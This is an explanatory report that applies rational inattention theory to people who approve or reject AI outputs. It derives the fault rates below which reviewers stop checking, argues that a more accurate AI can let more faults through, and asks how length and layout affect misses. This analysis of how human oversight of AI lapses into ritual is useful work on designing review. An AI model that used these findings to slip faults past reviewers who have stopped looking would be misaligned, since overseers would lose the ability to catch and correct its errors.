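# Limited attention in human review of AI outputs: what rational inattention predicts and what the evidence shows

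## Human review of AI outputs and the limits of attention

Many organisations that use AI have a person read its output and approve or reject it before anyone acts on it. Suppose an AI system has written a forty-page report for a city's water utility, recommending that the utility wait ten years before replacing a pumping station. An engineer has ten minutes to approve the report or send it back. On page 23, the demand forecast assumes that the city's population will grow by 0.4% a year. The city's own planners expect 1.4%, which over ten years means about 15% more people instead of 4%. Every calculation after that page is correct, and the summary on page one follows from the forecast. The engineer knows the planners' figure and would spot the mistake on reading the sentence, but ten minutes for forty pages is fifteen seconds a page, so the engineer will not read every sentence.

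The outcome depends on how the reviewer spends the ten minutes. Economists model such choices with the theory of *rational inattention*, in which people decide which information to process by weighing the benefit of better decisions against the effort of attending. There are other explanations of why people miss things, and the choice between them matters because they suggest different remedies. Here, a *reviewer* is the person who reads an AI output and approves or rejects it, and an *output* is whatever the AI hands over for review, such as an answer, a piece of code, a proposed action or a report.

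### Why a person still has to judge

Developers train language models partly on human ratings. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer raters preferred. People also judge the model's work once it is in use. For example, a programmer accepts a change to a codebase, or an office worker clicks "allow" on a *permission prompt*. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, shows this prompt to get approval before an action such as deleting a file.

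Much of this work is too large or too hard for people to check unaided. Methods that try to let them supervise it anyway are called *scalable oversight*. One gives the reviewer a second AI model that criticises the first one's answer, and another splits a big task into pieces small enough to check. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes overseeing many agents at once as a problem of allocating scarce human attention, since somebody has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny. He also raises the harder question of how less capable supervisors, human or machine, can oversee more capable systems.

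*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an article on governing AI output where losses from error are high, gives one reason to doubt that machines could take over the checking entirely. A person remains accountable for the result, so someone must verify the machine's verification, and the chain stops only when it reaches a human. Institutions could change that requirement, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a problem that would remain. If the AI that checks the work fails in the same ways as the AI that does it, the checker can miss the other's errors, and the share of work that appears verified can hold steady while its real quality falls.

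*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes which work the company delegates to Claude and which it leaves to people. Claude agents ran an open-ended AI safety research project and designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. If the rubric had rewarded the wrong thing, checking results against it would not have revealed the mistake. An automated Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human engineers had already let all of these bugs through, so a third is a good result, but the rest would have got past both the engineers and the tool.

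The amount to review is growing faster than people's reading speed. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck". For the third quarter, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which the company put average daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure the same thing, so the jump between them deserves some caution. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to review.

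Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare G, the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, with H, the rate at which a person can meaningfully verify them. While G stays below H, approval reflects understanding. Once G exceeds H by a large enough factor, they argue, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer glances at an easily checked signal, such as a green tick from the automated tests, and signs. The tick shows only that the code passed the tests somebody thought to write. The change can't be seen in the log, because a careful approval and an empty one leave the same entry.

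Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, without data, and one part of it looks too strong. They describe the shift to ritual as sudden and claim that not even partial verification can survive it. But a reviewer with time to read one output in five could surely read that one properly and approve the other four unread. Review would then get worse gradually, and much would depend on which output the reviewer picked.

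### The decision and its two errors

Each output is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it. A *miss* is a faulty output that the reviewer approves, and a *false rejection* is a sound output that the reviewer rejects. The *fault rate* is the share of outputs that are faulty before review, and the *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer approves.

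If a reviewer checks 100 reports, ten of them faulty, and rejects five of the faulty ones and none of the sound ones, the fault rate is 10% and the miss rate is 50%. Of the 95 approved reports, five are faulty, or about 5%. A manager who looks only at the approved reports will find about 95% of them sound and may conclude that review works well, although 90% would have been sound without any review.

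Reviewers can always miss fewer faults by rejecting more outputs, but they will also reject more sound ones. Someone who rejects everything never misses a fault, but the review is useless. How readily a reviewer should reject depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harms are rarely equal. If the water engineer approves the faulty report, the city may run short of pumping capacity in a decade, whereas sending back a sound one delays the utility by a few days.

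The number of faulty outputs that get through is the volume of outputs times the fault rate times the miss rate, so it can rise despite better review if volume grows enough. *Flow-by-Flow* gives an example in which applications to a review agency triple and better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half. The miss rate also depends on the fault rate. As the AI becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

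### What information consumes

The economist Herbert Simon explained in a 1971 essay why adding information can leave people no better informed. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". People who receive a lot of it therefore have to choose carefully what to read. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long passages from the essay.

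Simon also observed that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that friends calculate what the *New York Times* cost them, including the value of the hours they spent reading it. AI increases this imbalance because a forty-page report now takes almost no human time to produce but still takes as long to read.

His remedy was a design rule. A new system reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it puts out, so that it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A good AI summary meets this condition, but a summary can still leave out the one thing the reviewer needed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes this danger for agents. The user sees a concise result after the system has taken many steps, and the summary can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. The water report has the same flaw, since its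 first page summarizes the other thirty-nine briefly and accurately but omits the growth rate.

Simon's father taught him a different defence: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." The rule gives people time to find the flaw in an argument, and a ten-minute deadline removes that time.

### Measuring what a reviewer takes in

To build a theory on Simon's remark, economists needed a unit for how much information a person takes in, and they borrowed one from telecommunications. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. The unit is the *bit* when the logarithm is base 2, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Natural logarithms give a larger unit, the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits.

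A *channel* is the medium that carries a signal, and its *capacity* is the highest rate at which it can carry information. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype machine with 32 symbols, all of the same duration. Since 32 is 2⁵, each symbol can carry 5 bits, and a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. The actual rate of information can be lower, depending on what people send.

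Real possibilities are seldom equally likely, and *entropy* extends the measure to cover them. For an output that is faulty with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A reviewer who knows the fault rate has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the next output is faulty when the rate is 50%, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. The uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits at a rate of 10% and to 0.08 bits at 1%, where the reviewer is already nearly certain that the next output is sound.

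*Mutual information* is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the earlier example of 100 reports, ten of them faulty, the uncertainty about whether a report is faulty is 0.47 bits before the reviewer's verdict. The five rejected reports are all faulty, so no uncertainty remains about them. The 95 approved reports still include five faulty ones, which leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty on each. The average over all 100 reports is 0.28 bits, so the verdict carries 0.47 − 0.28 = 0.19 bits of information per report.

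A perfect reviewer's verdict would carry the full 0.47 bits. A verdict carries no information if the reviewer approves everything or rejects one report in ten at random, so an organisation's rejection rate alone doesn't prove that anyone is reading the reports.

Christopher Sims applied information theory to people's decisions in 2003. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the research that followed, that Sims put a hard limit on the mutual information between the state of the world and a person's actions. Other models, including the formal model of a reviewer, instead subtract from the person's payoff for each unit of information processed. In both versions, all the information is available, just as the engineer has all forty pages, but the capacity to process it is scarce, and people choose how to use that capacity.

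Shannon's measure leaves out meaning, which he considered irrelevant to the engineering problem. It also leaves out stakes. An uncertainty of 0.19 bits might concern a typing error or a pumping station, so a model has to include the consequences of errors separately. The measure doesn't depend directly on length either. At a given fault rate, the question "is this report faulty?" has the same entropy for two pages as for forty. Anyone who has searched a long document for one bad number will find that hard to accept, and the objection matters when the theory is applied to the length of outputs.

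### Three accounts of a miss

Suppose the engineer approves the water report with the 0.4% still in it. One explanation, from rational inattention, is *chosen inattention*. The engineer has seen thirty such reports, found few faults, and decided that reading the middle pages closely was not worth the effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues write that people often cannot avoid mistakes, but they can choose "what type of mistakes to minimize". A miss can then result from a sensible policy. If this account is right, misses should become less common when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, and more common as reviewers learn that faults are rare.

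Habituation or fatigue, rather than choice, may explain the engineer's inattention. *Habituation* is a weakening response to a repeated prompt, regardless of the effort and benefits of attending to it. Fatigue is tiredness that builds up over hours of work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes repeated approval requests eroding scrutiny "until review becomes reflexive". A sign of habituation or fatigue is a miss rate that rises with the number of recent reviews while the stakes, the fault rate and the effort of checking stay the same, and that falls again after a rest or a change in how the prompt looks.

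The remaining explanation is *automation bias*, in which reviewers trust automated output too much. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, they also stop maintaining an independent understanding of the task, so they miss errors in the output. An experiment could isolate this bias by giving two groups the same report and the same information about its likely accuracy, but telling only one group that a machine wrote it. If automation bias is at work, that group should miss more errors.

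The accounts are harder to separate in data than in theory. Much of the research measures *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and all three causes produce it. Trust and choice also overlap, because an engineer who believes that the AI rarely errs has a good reason to read less. Reading less is a sensible use of attention if that belief matches the AI's record, but it reflects bias if the belief is far too optimistic and survives contrary evidence. To tell the two apart, researchers must find out both the actual fault rate and what reviewers believe it to be.

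*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, summarises experiments on overreliance in which participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error became more salient. Both results are what we would expect if inattention is a choice. The effort result is clearer evidence, because salience doesn't change the consequences themselves, and a vivid reminder might also restore the attention of a reviewer who had lapsed out of habit. The guide dismisses simply telling reviewers to be more careful, which it says "treats attention as a personality trait". If inattention is a choice, such an appeal will do little by itself, because it doesn't make checking easier or a missed error more serious.

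## The rational inattention model of a reviewer

Rational inattention began as a theory of why prices and spending respond slowly to news. One of economists' usual explanations was a direct cost of making changes. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) showed that a limit on the information people can act on can play much the same role in a model. For example, a shop owner may keep last month's prices because they haven't noticed that their own costs have risen.

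Early applications dealt with quantities that can take any value, such as how much a household consumes. A reviewer has only two options, to approve or reject. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solved the problem for any finite list of actions, so its solution applies to this choice. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extended the solution to infinitely many actions, which would cover a reviewer who scores each output on a continuous scale.

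### What the reviewer maximises

Each output is in one of two states, sound or faulty, and the reviewer tries to make the following as large as possible:

expected payoff − λ × mutual information between state and verdict

The payoff depends on how well the verdict fits the state. The *attention cost* λ is the amount subtracted from the payoff for each unit of information the reviewer acquires.

Before opening an output, the reviewer in effect picks the probability of approving it if it is sound and the probability of approving it if it is faulty. Perfect review means picking 100% and 0%, which takes the most attention. Picking the same probability for both takes no attention, because the verdict then doesn't depend on whether the output is sound. Most of the interesting behaviour is in between, where the reviewer is usually right and saves some effort.

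Matějka and McKay prove that two numbers are enough to describe a reviewer's thinking. A reviewer who distinguishes "almost certainly fine" from "probably fine", but approves in both cases, has spent attention on a distinction that doesn't affect the decision. The best strategy never does this, so it sorts outputs into two groups and leaves the reviewer equally confident about every output in the same group.

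Matějka and McKay suggest thinking of the effort of acquiring information as the effort of asking yes-or-no questions. The mutual information is then proportional to the average number of questions asked. That average can be less than one per output, because one question can cover several outputs. If 10% of reports are faulty, the question "is anything wrong in these seven?" has a nearly even chance of either answer, so it yields about one bit of information about the seven reports together.

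*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) instead interprets the cost of information as the value of the person's attention in other tasks. The paper discusses a manager, but the idea also applies to a reviewer. Time spent on one output leaves less for the others, so λ is high when the queue is long, even if each output is easy to read.

Sims's model fixes a person's capacity for information. A model that instead puts a penalty on information predicts the same kind of behaviour for a single decision, but the predictions differ when the stakes change. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* that under a fixed capacity, higher stakes change only how people divide their attention. With a penalty, higher stakes can also increase their total attention. An organisation that holds its reviewers more strictly to account to increase their total attention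 is therefore assuming that the penalty model applies.

### The logit rule

Matějka and McKay found that the best strategy follows a *logit* rule, a formula that economists had long used to describe choices with some randomness in them. For a reviewer it is

P(approve | state) = q e^(A/λ) / [q e^(A/λ) + (1 − q) e^(R/λ)]

where A and R are the payoffs from approving and rejecting an output in that state, and q is the share of all outputs that the reviewer approves. The denominator makes the probabilities of approving and rejecting add up to one. The rule is easier to read as odds:

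odds of approving this output = usual odds of approving × e^((A − R)/λ)

The usual odds of approval, q to 1 − q, reflect what the reviewer expected before looking. The other factor reflects what the reviewer learned, and it raises the odds when approving is the better choice and lowers them when rejecting is. When λ is large, this factor is close to 1, so the reviewer treats sound and faulty outputs almost alike. As λ approaches zero, the factor becomes very large for sound outputs and very small for faulty ones, and the reviewer's error rate falls to zero.

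The share q comes from the reviewer's own strategy, so it must be consistent with the verdicts the rule produces. The model also has a condition for leaving an option out altogether, which Engh restates using the ratio of e^(payoff/λ) to the denominator of the logit rule. Averaged over the states, this ratio must equal 1 for any action the person sometimes takes, and it can't exceed 1 for an action the person never takes.

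Maćkowiak and colleagues apply the rule to an employer who decides whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality. The employer rarely rejects an excellent candidate or hires a terrible one, but often misjudges marginal ones, because those mistakes matter little. In one numerical example, each applicant is half a unit better or worse than the employer's alternative. When at least about nine in ten are better, the employer hires everyone without evaluating them. A reviewer of AI outputs makes the same kind of decision, except that approving a bad output and rejecting a good one usually do different amounts of harm.

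### When the reviewer stops looking

Let p be the fault rate, L the loss from approving a faulty output, and c the loss from rejecting a sound one. Correct decisions have a payoff of 0. The results below were derived for this report by substituting these losses into Matějka and McKay's rule.

Suppose the reviewer approves everything. The condition for never rejecting is then

p e^(L/λ) + (1 − p) e^(−c/λ) ≤ 1

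The first term covers the faulty outputs, on which a rejection would save L, and the second covers the sound ones, on which it would waste c. If faults are rare enough, the first term is too small to push the sum above 1. Solving for p gives the *inattention threshold*:

p* = (e^(c/λ) − 1) / (e^((c+L)/λ) − 1)

At or below this fault rate, the reviewer approves everything without looking. Each look would cost more than it could be expected to save.

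Above the threshold the reviewer does look, and something less obvious happens. Let a be the share of approved outputs that are faulty, and r the share of rejected outputs that are faulty. Combining the logit rule with Bayes' rule for updating probabilities gives

a / r = e^(−L/λ)  and  (1 − r) / (1 − a) = e^(−c/λ)

The AI's fault rate p appears in neither equation. Solving them gives a = p*, so the fault rate among approved outputs stays at the threshold whenever the reviewer attends and approves some outputs. A better AI lowers that rate only once p falls below p*.

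This makes sense if we think of p* as the reviewer's standard for approval. The two costs and the price of attention determine that standard, and the reviewer looks for evidence until the remaining risk is low enough to meet it. When the AI improves, outputs start out closer to the standard. The reviewer then needs less evidence and gathers less, so the approved outputs end up no safer than before.

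The fault rate also has an upper threshold, r, at or above which the reviewer rejects every output unread. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt derived both thresholds for a general pair of costs. Their formulas match the ones here when their probability of a good state is read as the probability that an output is sound. They also found that if the two errors are equally costly, the share of correct decisions is the same at every fault rate between the thresholds.

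The gap between the thresholds depends on λ. If attention carries no penalty (λ = 0), the reviewer looks at everything. As λ grows, both thresholds approach c/(c + L), the fault rate at which approving everything and rejecting everything have the same expected loss. A reviewer who can't look at any outputs would approve everything if the fault rate were below that value and reject everything if it were above.

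### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer loses 1 unit of payoff for a false rejection, 10 for a miss and 4 for each nat of information acquired. The inattention threshold is then an error rate of (e^0.25 − 1)/(e^2.75 − 1), or about 1.9%, below which the reviewer approves everything without looking. Above the upper threshold, about 24%, the reviewer rejects everything without looking. A reviewer who couldn't look at all would switch from approving to rejecting at 1/11, or 9.1%.

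| Fault rate | Share approved | Miss rate | Sound outputs rejected | Faults passed per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 12% | 32% | 12 |
| 5% | 86% | 33% | 11% | 17 |
| 3% | 95% | 61% | 4% | 18 |
| 2% | 99.7% | 97% | 0.2% | 19 |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10 |

When the AI's fault rate falls from 10% to 2%, more faults get through review. If the reviewer still missed only 12% of faults, about 2 faults per 1,000 outputs would get through instead of 19. Below the threshold, further improvement does reduce the number that get through, because the reviewer has stopped checking and every remaining fault is released. But the fault rate has to fall below about 1.2% before fewer faults get through than at the original 10% rate.

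The odds form of the rule shows how a reviewer can check outputs and still approve most of the faulty ones. With these parameter values, the odds of approving a faulty output are the usual odds of approval divided by 12.2. At a fault rate of 10%, the usual odds are only 1.7 to 1, so faulty outputs rarely pass. At 3%, the usual odds are about 19.5 to 1, which leaves odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of approving a faulty output. In the model, this happens because checking takes effort and the reviewer correctly believes that faults are rare, though an observer might call it automation bias.

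The reviewer's behavior at a 2% fault rate is not a mistake by the reviewer's own payoffs. At a fault rate of 10%, the combined loss from attention and errors would be 1.30 units per output if the reviewer made certain of every output, and 0.90 if the reviewer rejected everything unread. The best strategy reduces the loss to about 0.65, of which roughly 0.25 comes from attention and the rest from errors. At a fault rate of 2%, the total loss is only 0.20, so the better AI has made the reviewer better off, mostly by reducing false rejections and effort.

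The organisation may see this differently, because L is the cost of a miss to the reviewer. The engineer who approves the faulty water report may have changed jobs by the time the city runs short of pumping capacity. Suppose a miss harms the organisation more than about 39 times as much as a false rejection, but the reviewer acts as if the ratio were 10. Ignoring the cost of attention, the organisation then does worse when the AI's fault rate falls from 10% to 2%, because the seven additional faults that get through per 1,000 outputs outweigh the roughly 280 false rejections avoided.

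Making checks easier greatly reduces missed faults in this model. Halving λ from 4 to 2 lowers the inattention threshold from 1.9% to about 0.3%. At a fault rate of 2%, the miss rate falls from 97% to 13%, and only 2 or 3 faults pass per 1,000 outputs. The improvement comes from the reviewer starting to check carefully, rather than working through the same material twice as fast. With λ = 4, the reviewer had almost given up at this fault rate, but careful checking becomes worthwhile once it takes little enough effort.

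### What the model predicts

The miss rate should fall when the stakes rise. Doubling both losses has the same effect on the verdicts as halving λ, so an organisation could in principle get the improvement just described either way. If the loss the reviewer feels from a miss falls from 10 to 5 while the other figures stay the same, the inattention threshold rises from 1.9% to 8.2%.

Higher stakes do not always make reviewers look harder. If managers complain about delays, they raise c, the penalty for a false rejection. Doubling c to 2 raises the threshold fault rate for looking to 3.4%, so a reviewer facing a fault rate of 3% stops looking. A field study that recorded only "higher stakes", and not which error's penalty had risen, could easily get the sign of the effect on attention wrong.

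Attention should also fall as λ rises, whether because outputs become harder to check or because the queue grows. The more distinctive prediction is that attention should fall to zero once faults are rare enough. A reviewer who is tired or trusts machines too much might also miss more faults as they become rarer, but neither explanation implies a fault rate, calculable in advance, below which the reviewer stops checking.

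The model also predicts that approved outputs will have the same fault rate however accurate the AI is, as long as the reviewer pays attention and approves some outputs. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a more general form of this property, in which a small change in people's initial beliefs often doesn't change their final beliefs. Researchers could test the prediction about fault rates with two versions of an AI system that differ in accuracy, provided that reviewers know the accuracy of each and the faults are equally hard to find.

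In the model, reviewers miss harmful faults less often than trivial ones. If a reviewer approves 95% of all outputs and λ = 4, the logit rule gives a miss rate of 92% for faults with a harm of 2, 61% for faults with a harm of 10, and 11% for faults with a harm of 20. These rates assume that the reviewer can aim questions at the harmful faults. That is plausible for an error in a demand forecast's growth rate, since an engineer knows such numbers matter, but much less plausible for an unfamiliar kind of error.

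### How can anyone choose what to ignore?

A common objection to the theory is that the engineer can't decide to skip page 23 as not worth reading without knowing what is on it, and finding out means reading it.

In the rational inattention model, the reviewer chooses a policy before seeing any particular output. The policy might be to compare every growth assumption with the planners' figures and skim everything else. Choosing it doesn't require knowing what a particular page contains, but it does require some idea of where faults usually are and how much they matter. Employers do something similar when they decide, before meeting a candidate, how long the interview will last and what to ask.

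A further objection is that finding the best policy is hard, and a person with limited attention has little to spare for it. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that rational inattention is an "as-if" model, which doesn't require anyone to calculate anything. People may think about the problem once and reuse the answer, or learn a good policy gradually through experience. For example, a manager who looks at hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to read, and a driver knows where to look for road signs.

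They accept that this reply has limits. They expect the model to work best for repeated decisions and less well for sudden, unfamiliar ones. For example, the practised driver is unlikely to look in exactly the right place when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins.

Reviewing AI outputs fits the favourable case only in part. Reviewers get plenty of repetition; an engineer may have already read thirty similar reports. But experience improves a reviewer's policy only if the reviewer finds out about mistakes, and people may not discover for ten years that a demand forecast was bad. A new version of the AI may also make different kinds of errors from the old one, and a reviewer whose policy suited the old errors will then look in the wrong places.

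The model doesn't require the reviewer to know the true fault rate, as another objection assumes. It only requires the reviewer to act sensibly on a belief about that rate, and the verdicts then depend on the belief. A wrong belief can be very harmful, though, because it distorts both what reviewers look at and what they conclude. In the worked example, suppose the reviewer believes that 1.5% of outputs are faulty when the real figure is 5%. The believed rate is below the threshold, so the reviewer approves everything, and 50 faults per 1,000 outputs get through instead of the 17 that would pass with a correct belief. A reviewer who has stopped looking won't discover the error by reviewing, so the correction has to come from somewhere else, such as an audit or an accident.

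The Shannon cost is also doubtful. It assumes that the reviewer can ask any question about the material, and that the cost depends only on how much the answer reveals. Someone searching forty pages for one bad number may have no way to ask such a question, and other cost functions give different predictions about length. Much of the model would still hold under a different cost function. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that most models with costly information predict more responsive choices when the stakes rise or information becomes easier to get. However, the exact formula for the threshold and the logit shape depend on Shannon's measure.

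### Can the theory fit any behaviour?

The rational inattention model can explain a reviewer's behavior only if some pattern of verdicts would contradict it. Otherwise, an economist can always say that looking for a fault was worth the effort if the reviewer caught it and wasn't if the reviewer missed it.

An ordinary approval log doesn't show why a reviewer approved a faulty report. The reviewer may have overlooked the fault, or may have seen it and thought it harmless. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, argues that choices alone don't separate what people want from what they notice, and recommends recording how often people take each action in each true state of the world. For a reviewer, this means having someone recheck a sample of both the approved and the rejected outputs to find out which were faulty.

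With such data, researchers can test two conditions without knowing the cost of attention or assuming that it takes Shannon's form. The first, which Caplin and colleagues credit to Caplin and Daniel Martin, is called *No Improving Action Switches*. It requires people to use what they have learned well enough that they could not do better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. With the costs in the worked example, approving a pile of outputs makes sense only if no more than 9.1% of them are faulty. Suppose an audit finds that 12% of the outputs a reviewer approved are faulty. Approving them cost an average of 1.2 units each, while rejecting them all would have cost 0.88. Even extreme inattention would not justify approving them, because rejecting the whole pile requires no further reading.

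The other condition, *No Improving Attention Cycles*, comes from work by Caplin and Mark Dean. It requires that people couldn't have done better overall by reassigning their attention among situations with different stakes. Suppose a reviewer checks two batches of 100 outputs, each with ten faulty ones. Each miss causes a loss of 10 in the routine batch and 20 in the serious batch. The reviewer misses two faults in the routine batch and five in the serious one, with equal numbers of false rejections. The total loss from misses is 2 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 120. If the reviewer had swapped the attention given to the two batches, the loss would have been 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90, for the same total effort. The behaviour therefore isn't optimal, however much effort each level of attention takes. The full condition also covers cycles through more than two situations.

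A reviewer behaves as if choosing information optimally under some cost of attention if and only if the verdicts satisfy both conditions. The fixed-capacity version of the model adds a stricter test, that the reviewer is no more accurate in the serious batch than in the routine one. A reviewer with fixed capacity could have reached the same accuracy in the routine batch, and would have done so because it reduces losses there too. Caplin and colleagues found that people fail this stricter test in most of the visual tasks they re-analysed, which supports the version in which attention is costly over the one in which its supply is fixed.

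The model with Shannon's cost makes still more specific claims. The two equations for a and r each provide a way to calculate λ from audited verdicts:

λ = L / ln(r/a)  and  λ = c / ln[(1 − a)/(1 − r)]

In the worked example, 1.94% of approved outputs and 23.6% of rejected outputs are faulty, and both formulas give λ = 4. If the two formulas gave 4 and 9 on a real reviewer's data, the Shannon version would be wrong for that reviewer, even if both more general conditions held.

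These tests assume that the researcher knows the stakes as the reviewer sees them, and that the reviewer has a roughly accurate idea of the fault rate. Experimenters in a laboratory can pay for correct answers and announce the fault rate, but a reviewer who fails a test in an office may be irrational, may have the wrong idea of the fault rate, or may care about something the researcher left out, such as not annoying a colleague. Planting known faults to measure the miss rate can also change how carefully the reviewer looks. The model predicts that the reviewer will look harder if there are enough planted faults to raise the fault rate noticeably and the reviewer learns of them.

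The theory becomes hard to refute if researchers can change λ after the fact. If a reviewer catches fewer faults at the end of a long shift, a researcher could attribute this to a higher λ, and fatigue would then count as rational inattention. Attention probably does take more effort late in a shift, but a λ inferred only from the misses it is supposed to explain adds nothing to a description of those misses. The model can be tested when researchers hold λ fixed across the situations they compare, or change it in a known way, for example by making the same outputs easier to check.

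## What the theory predicts about length and structure

In the model with Shannon's cost, shortening an output does not make it easier to check. Suppose the AI padded a four-page water report to forty pages with material that has no bearing on whether the forecast is right. The model predicts that the reviewer would miss the same share of faulty reports at either length. With the costs in the earlier worked example and a fault rate of 5%, that share is 33%.

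### Invariance under compression

The verdict depends on whether the report contains a fault, not on which page the fault is on. At a fault rate of 5%, finding out whether a report is faulty takes 0.29 bits. Finding out the page as well would take a total of 0.55 bits for a forty-page report, if the fault is equally likely to be on any page, and more for a longer one. The best strategy never includes finding the page, so it doesn't depend on the report's length.

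Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property *invariance under compression*. It concerns groups of states where each action has the same payoff in every state. For example, a report might be sound, have a wrong growth rate on page 3, or have the same wrong growth rate on page 23. If the two faults do equal harm, the reviewer must approve equally often in both faulty states. Merging those two states into one with their combined probability must also leave the approval rates unchanged.

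The three economists consider a broad family of attention costs, in which the cost of information is the average reduction in some measure of uncertainty. They prove that Shannon's measure is the only one in the family that gives this invariance. A researcher who observes one problem in which people pay attention can work out λ, which fixes the model's predictions for all other problems. A researcher could therefore estimate λ from reviews of two-page reports and use it to predict the miss rate for forty-page ones. If the prediction failed, the model would have no free parameter to adjust.

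The result also applies to layout. Adding a summary, moving the assumptions to the front or printing them in bold changes neither the payoffs nor the chance of a fault, so the verdicts stay the same. But the result holds only when the fault rate is the same. A long output often contains more work than a short one, and therefore more opportunities for error, so reviewers in the model can treat it differently.

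Shannon's cost suits a reviewer who can ask any question about the report. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that it implies people can learn which group of possibilities contains the truth without learning more about which possibility in that group is true. Here, the engineer could learn that the forty pages contain a fault without learning anything about where it is. A well-informed colleague could tell the engineer that, but the engineer couldn't learn it by reading, because reading a page gives information about that page.

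If padding raises reviewers' miss rate when the fault rate is known and constant, the Shannon version of the theory is wrong for those reviewers. They may still be choosing their attention rationally under some other measure of the effort it takes.

### When faults resemble sound work

People find it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90. Under Shannon's cost function, the two tasks are equally hard if the payoffs and prior probabilities are the same. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) describes this as a common objection to the function, which doesn't account for *perceptual distance*, or how easily people can tell two possibilities apart.

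Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, build that notion in. They group states into *neighbourhoods*, sets of states that are hard to tell apart, and a state can belong to more than one. The cost of attention is then a sum over neighbourhoods:

cost = Σ (weight of the neighbourhood) × (chance that the true state is in it) × (information acquired about which of its states is true)

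This version uses Shannon's measure within each neighbourhood. Telling apart two states that share no neighbourhood adds nothing to the cost. If all states belong to a single neighbourhood, the formula reduces to Shannon's cost.

Suppose the engineer should reject any forecast with a growth rate below 1.2%, and that all such forecasts do equal harm. With Shannon's cost, the engineer approves a forecast of 1.1% exactly as often as one of 0.4%, and the approval rate jumps at 1.2%. With neighbourhoods made up of adjacent growth rates, the approval rate rises smoothly, so the engineer approves the 1.1% forecast more often than the 0.4% one. The smooth curve is closer to how people behave. Hébert and Woodford cite a classic experiment in which people had to say quickly whether a two-digit number was above or below a threshold such as 65. They were slower and made more mistakes when the number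 was close to the threshold, and matching first digits did not fully explain the effect.

The theory predicts that reviewers are more likely to miss a fault that looks like sound work than a glaring one that does the same harm. Layout can also matter if it changes how easily people can tell a sound output from a faulty one. Printing the planners' 1.4% beside the forecast's 0.4% gives the engineer no new information, but it makes the difference much easier to see.

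The theory doesn't specify in advance which outputs are neighbours, so it makes no definite prediction about padding. If reviewers miss more faults in long reports, a researcher could always say that length made the sound and faulty versions look more alike. To avoid this, the researcher would have to measure similarity separately before looking at the verdicts, for example by timing how long people take to tell pairs of outputs apart.

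Irrelevant features can also affect judgment under neighbourhood-based costs. Hébert and Woodford consider a state with several dimensions, only one of which affects the payoff. With Shannon's cost, people learn only about that dimension. With one of the neighbourhood-based costs, they instead receive the signal that varies most closely with it, and this signal can also reflect the other dimensions. If well-written reports tend to be correct, a reviewer's impression of correctness could then depend partly on the writing.

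### When the reviewer has to search

Information is sometimes available in only one form, and the main cost is then making the observation. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Sims, in which a prospector has to drill a test well to find out whether there is oil underground. An engineer looking for one bad number faces a similar *search cost*, a cost of attention that grows with the number of places inspected. The simple model below was derived for this report and is not a published result.

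An output has N steps, such as lines in a calculation. With probability p it contains one fault, equally likely to be in any step, and otherwise none. Reading a step takes effort k and always reveals a fault if there is one. The reviewer rejects the output on finding the fault, and can stop reading and approve it at any time. Approving a faulty output causes a loss of L. The fault rate p is low enough that a reviewer who reads nothing prefers to approve. With the earlier losses of 10 and 1, this means p is below 9.1%.

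The first step contains the fault with probability p/N, so reading it saves pL/N on average and costs k. Reading is therefore worthwhile up to a length of about

N* = pL/k

With a fault rate of 5%, L = 10 and k = 0.005, the limit is about 100 steps. The reviewer reads all of a shorter output and none of a longer one.

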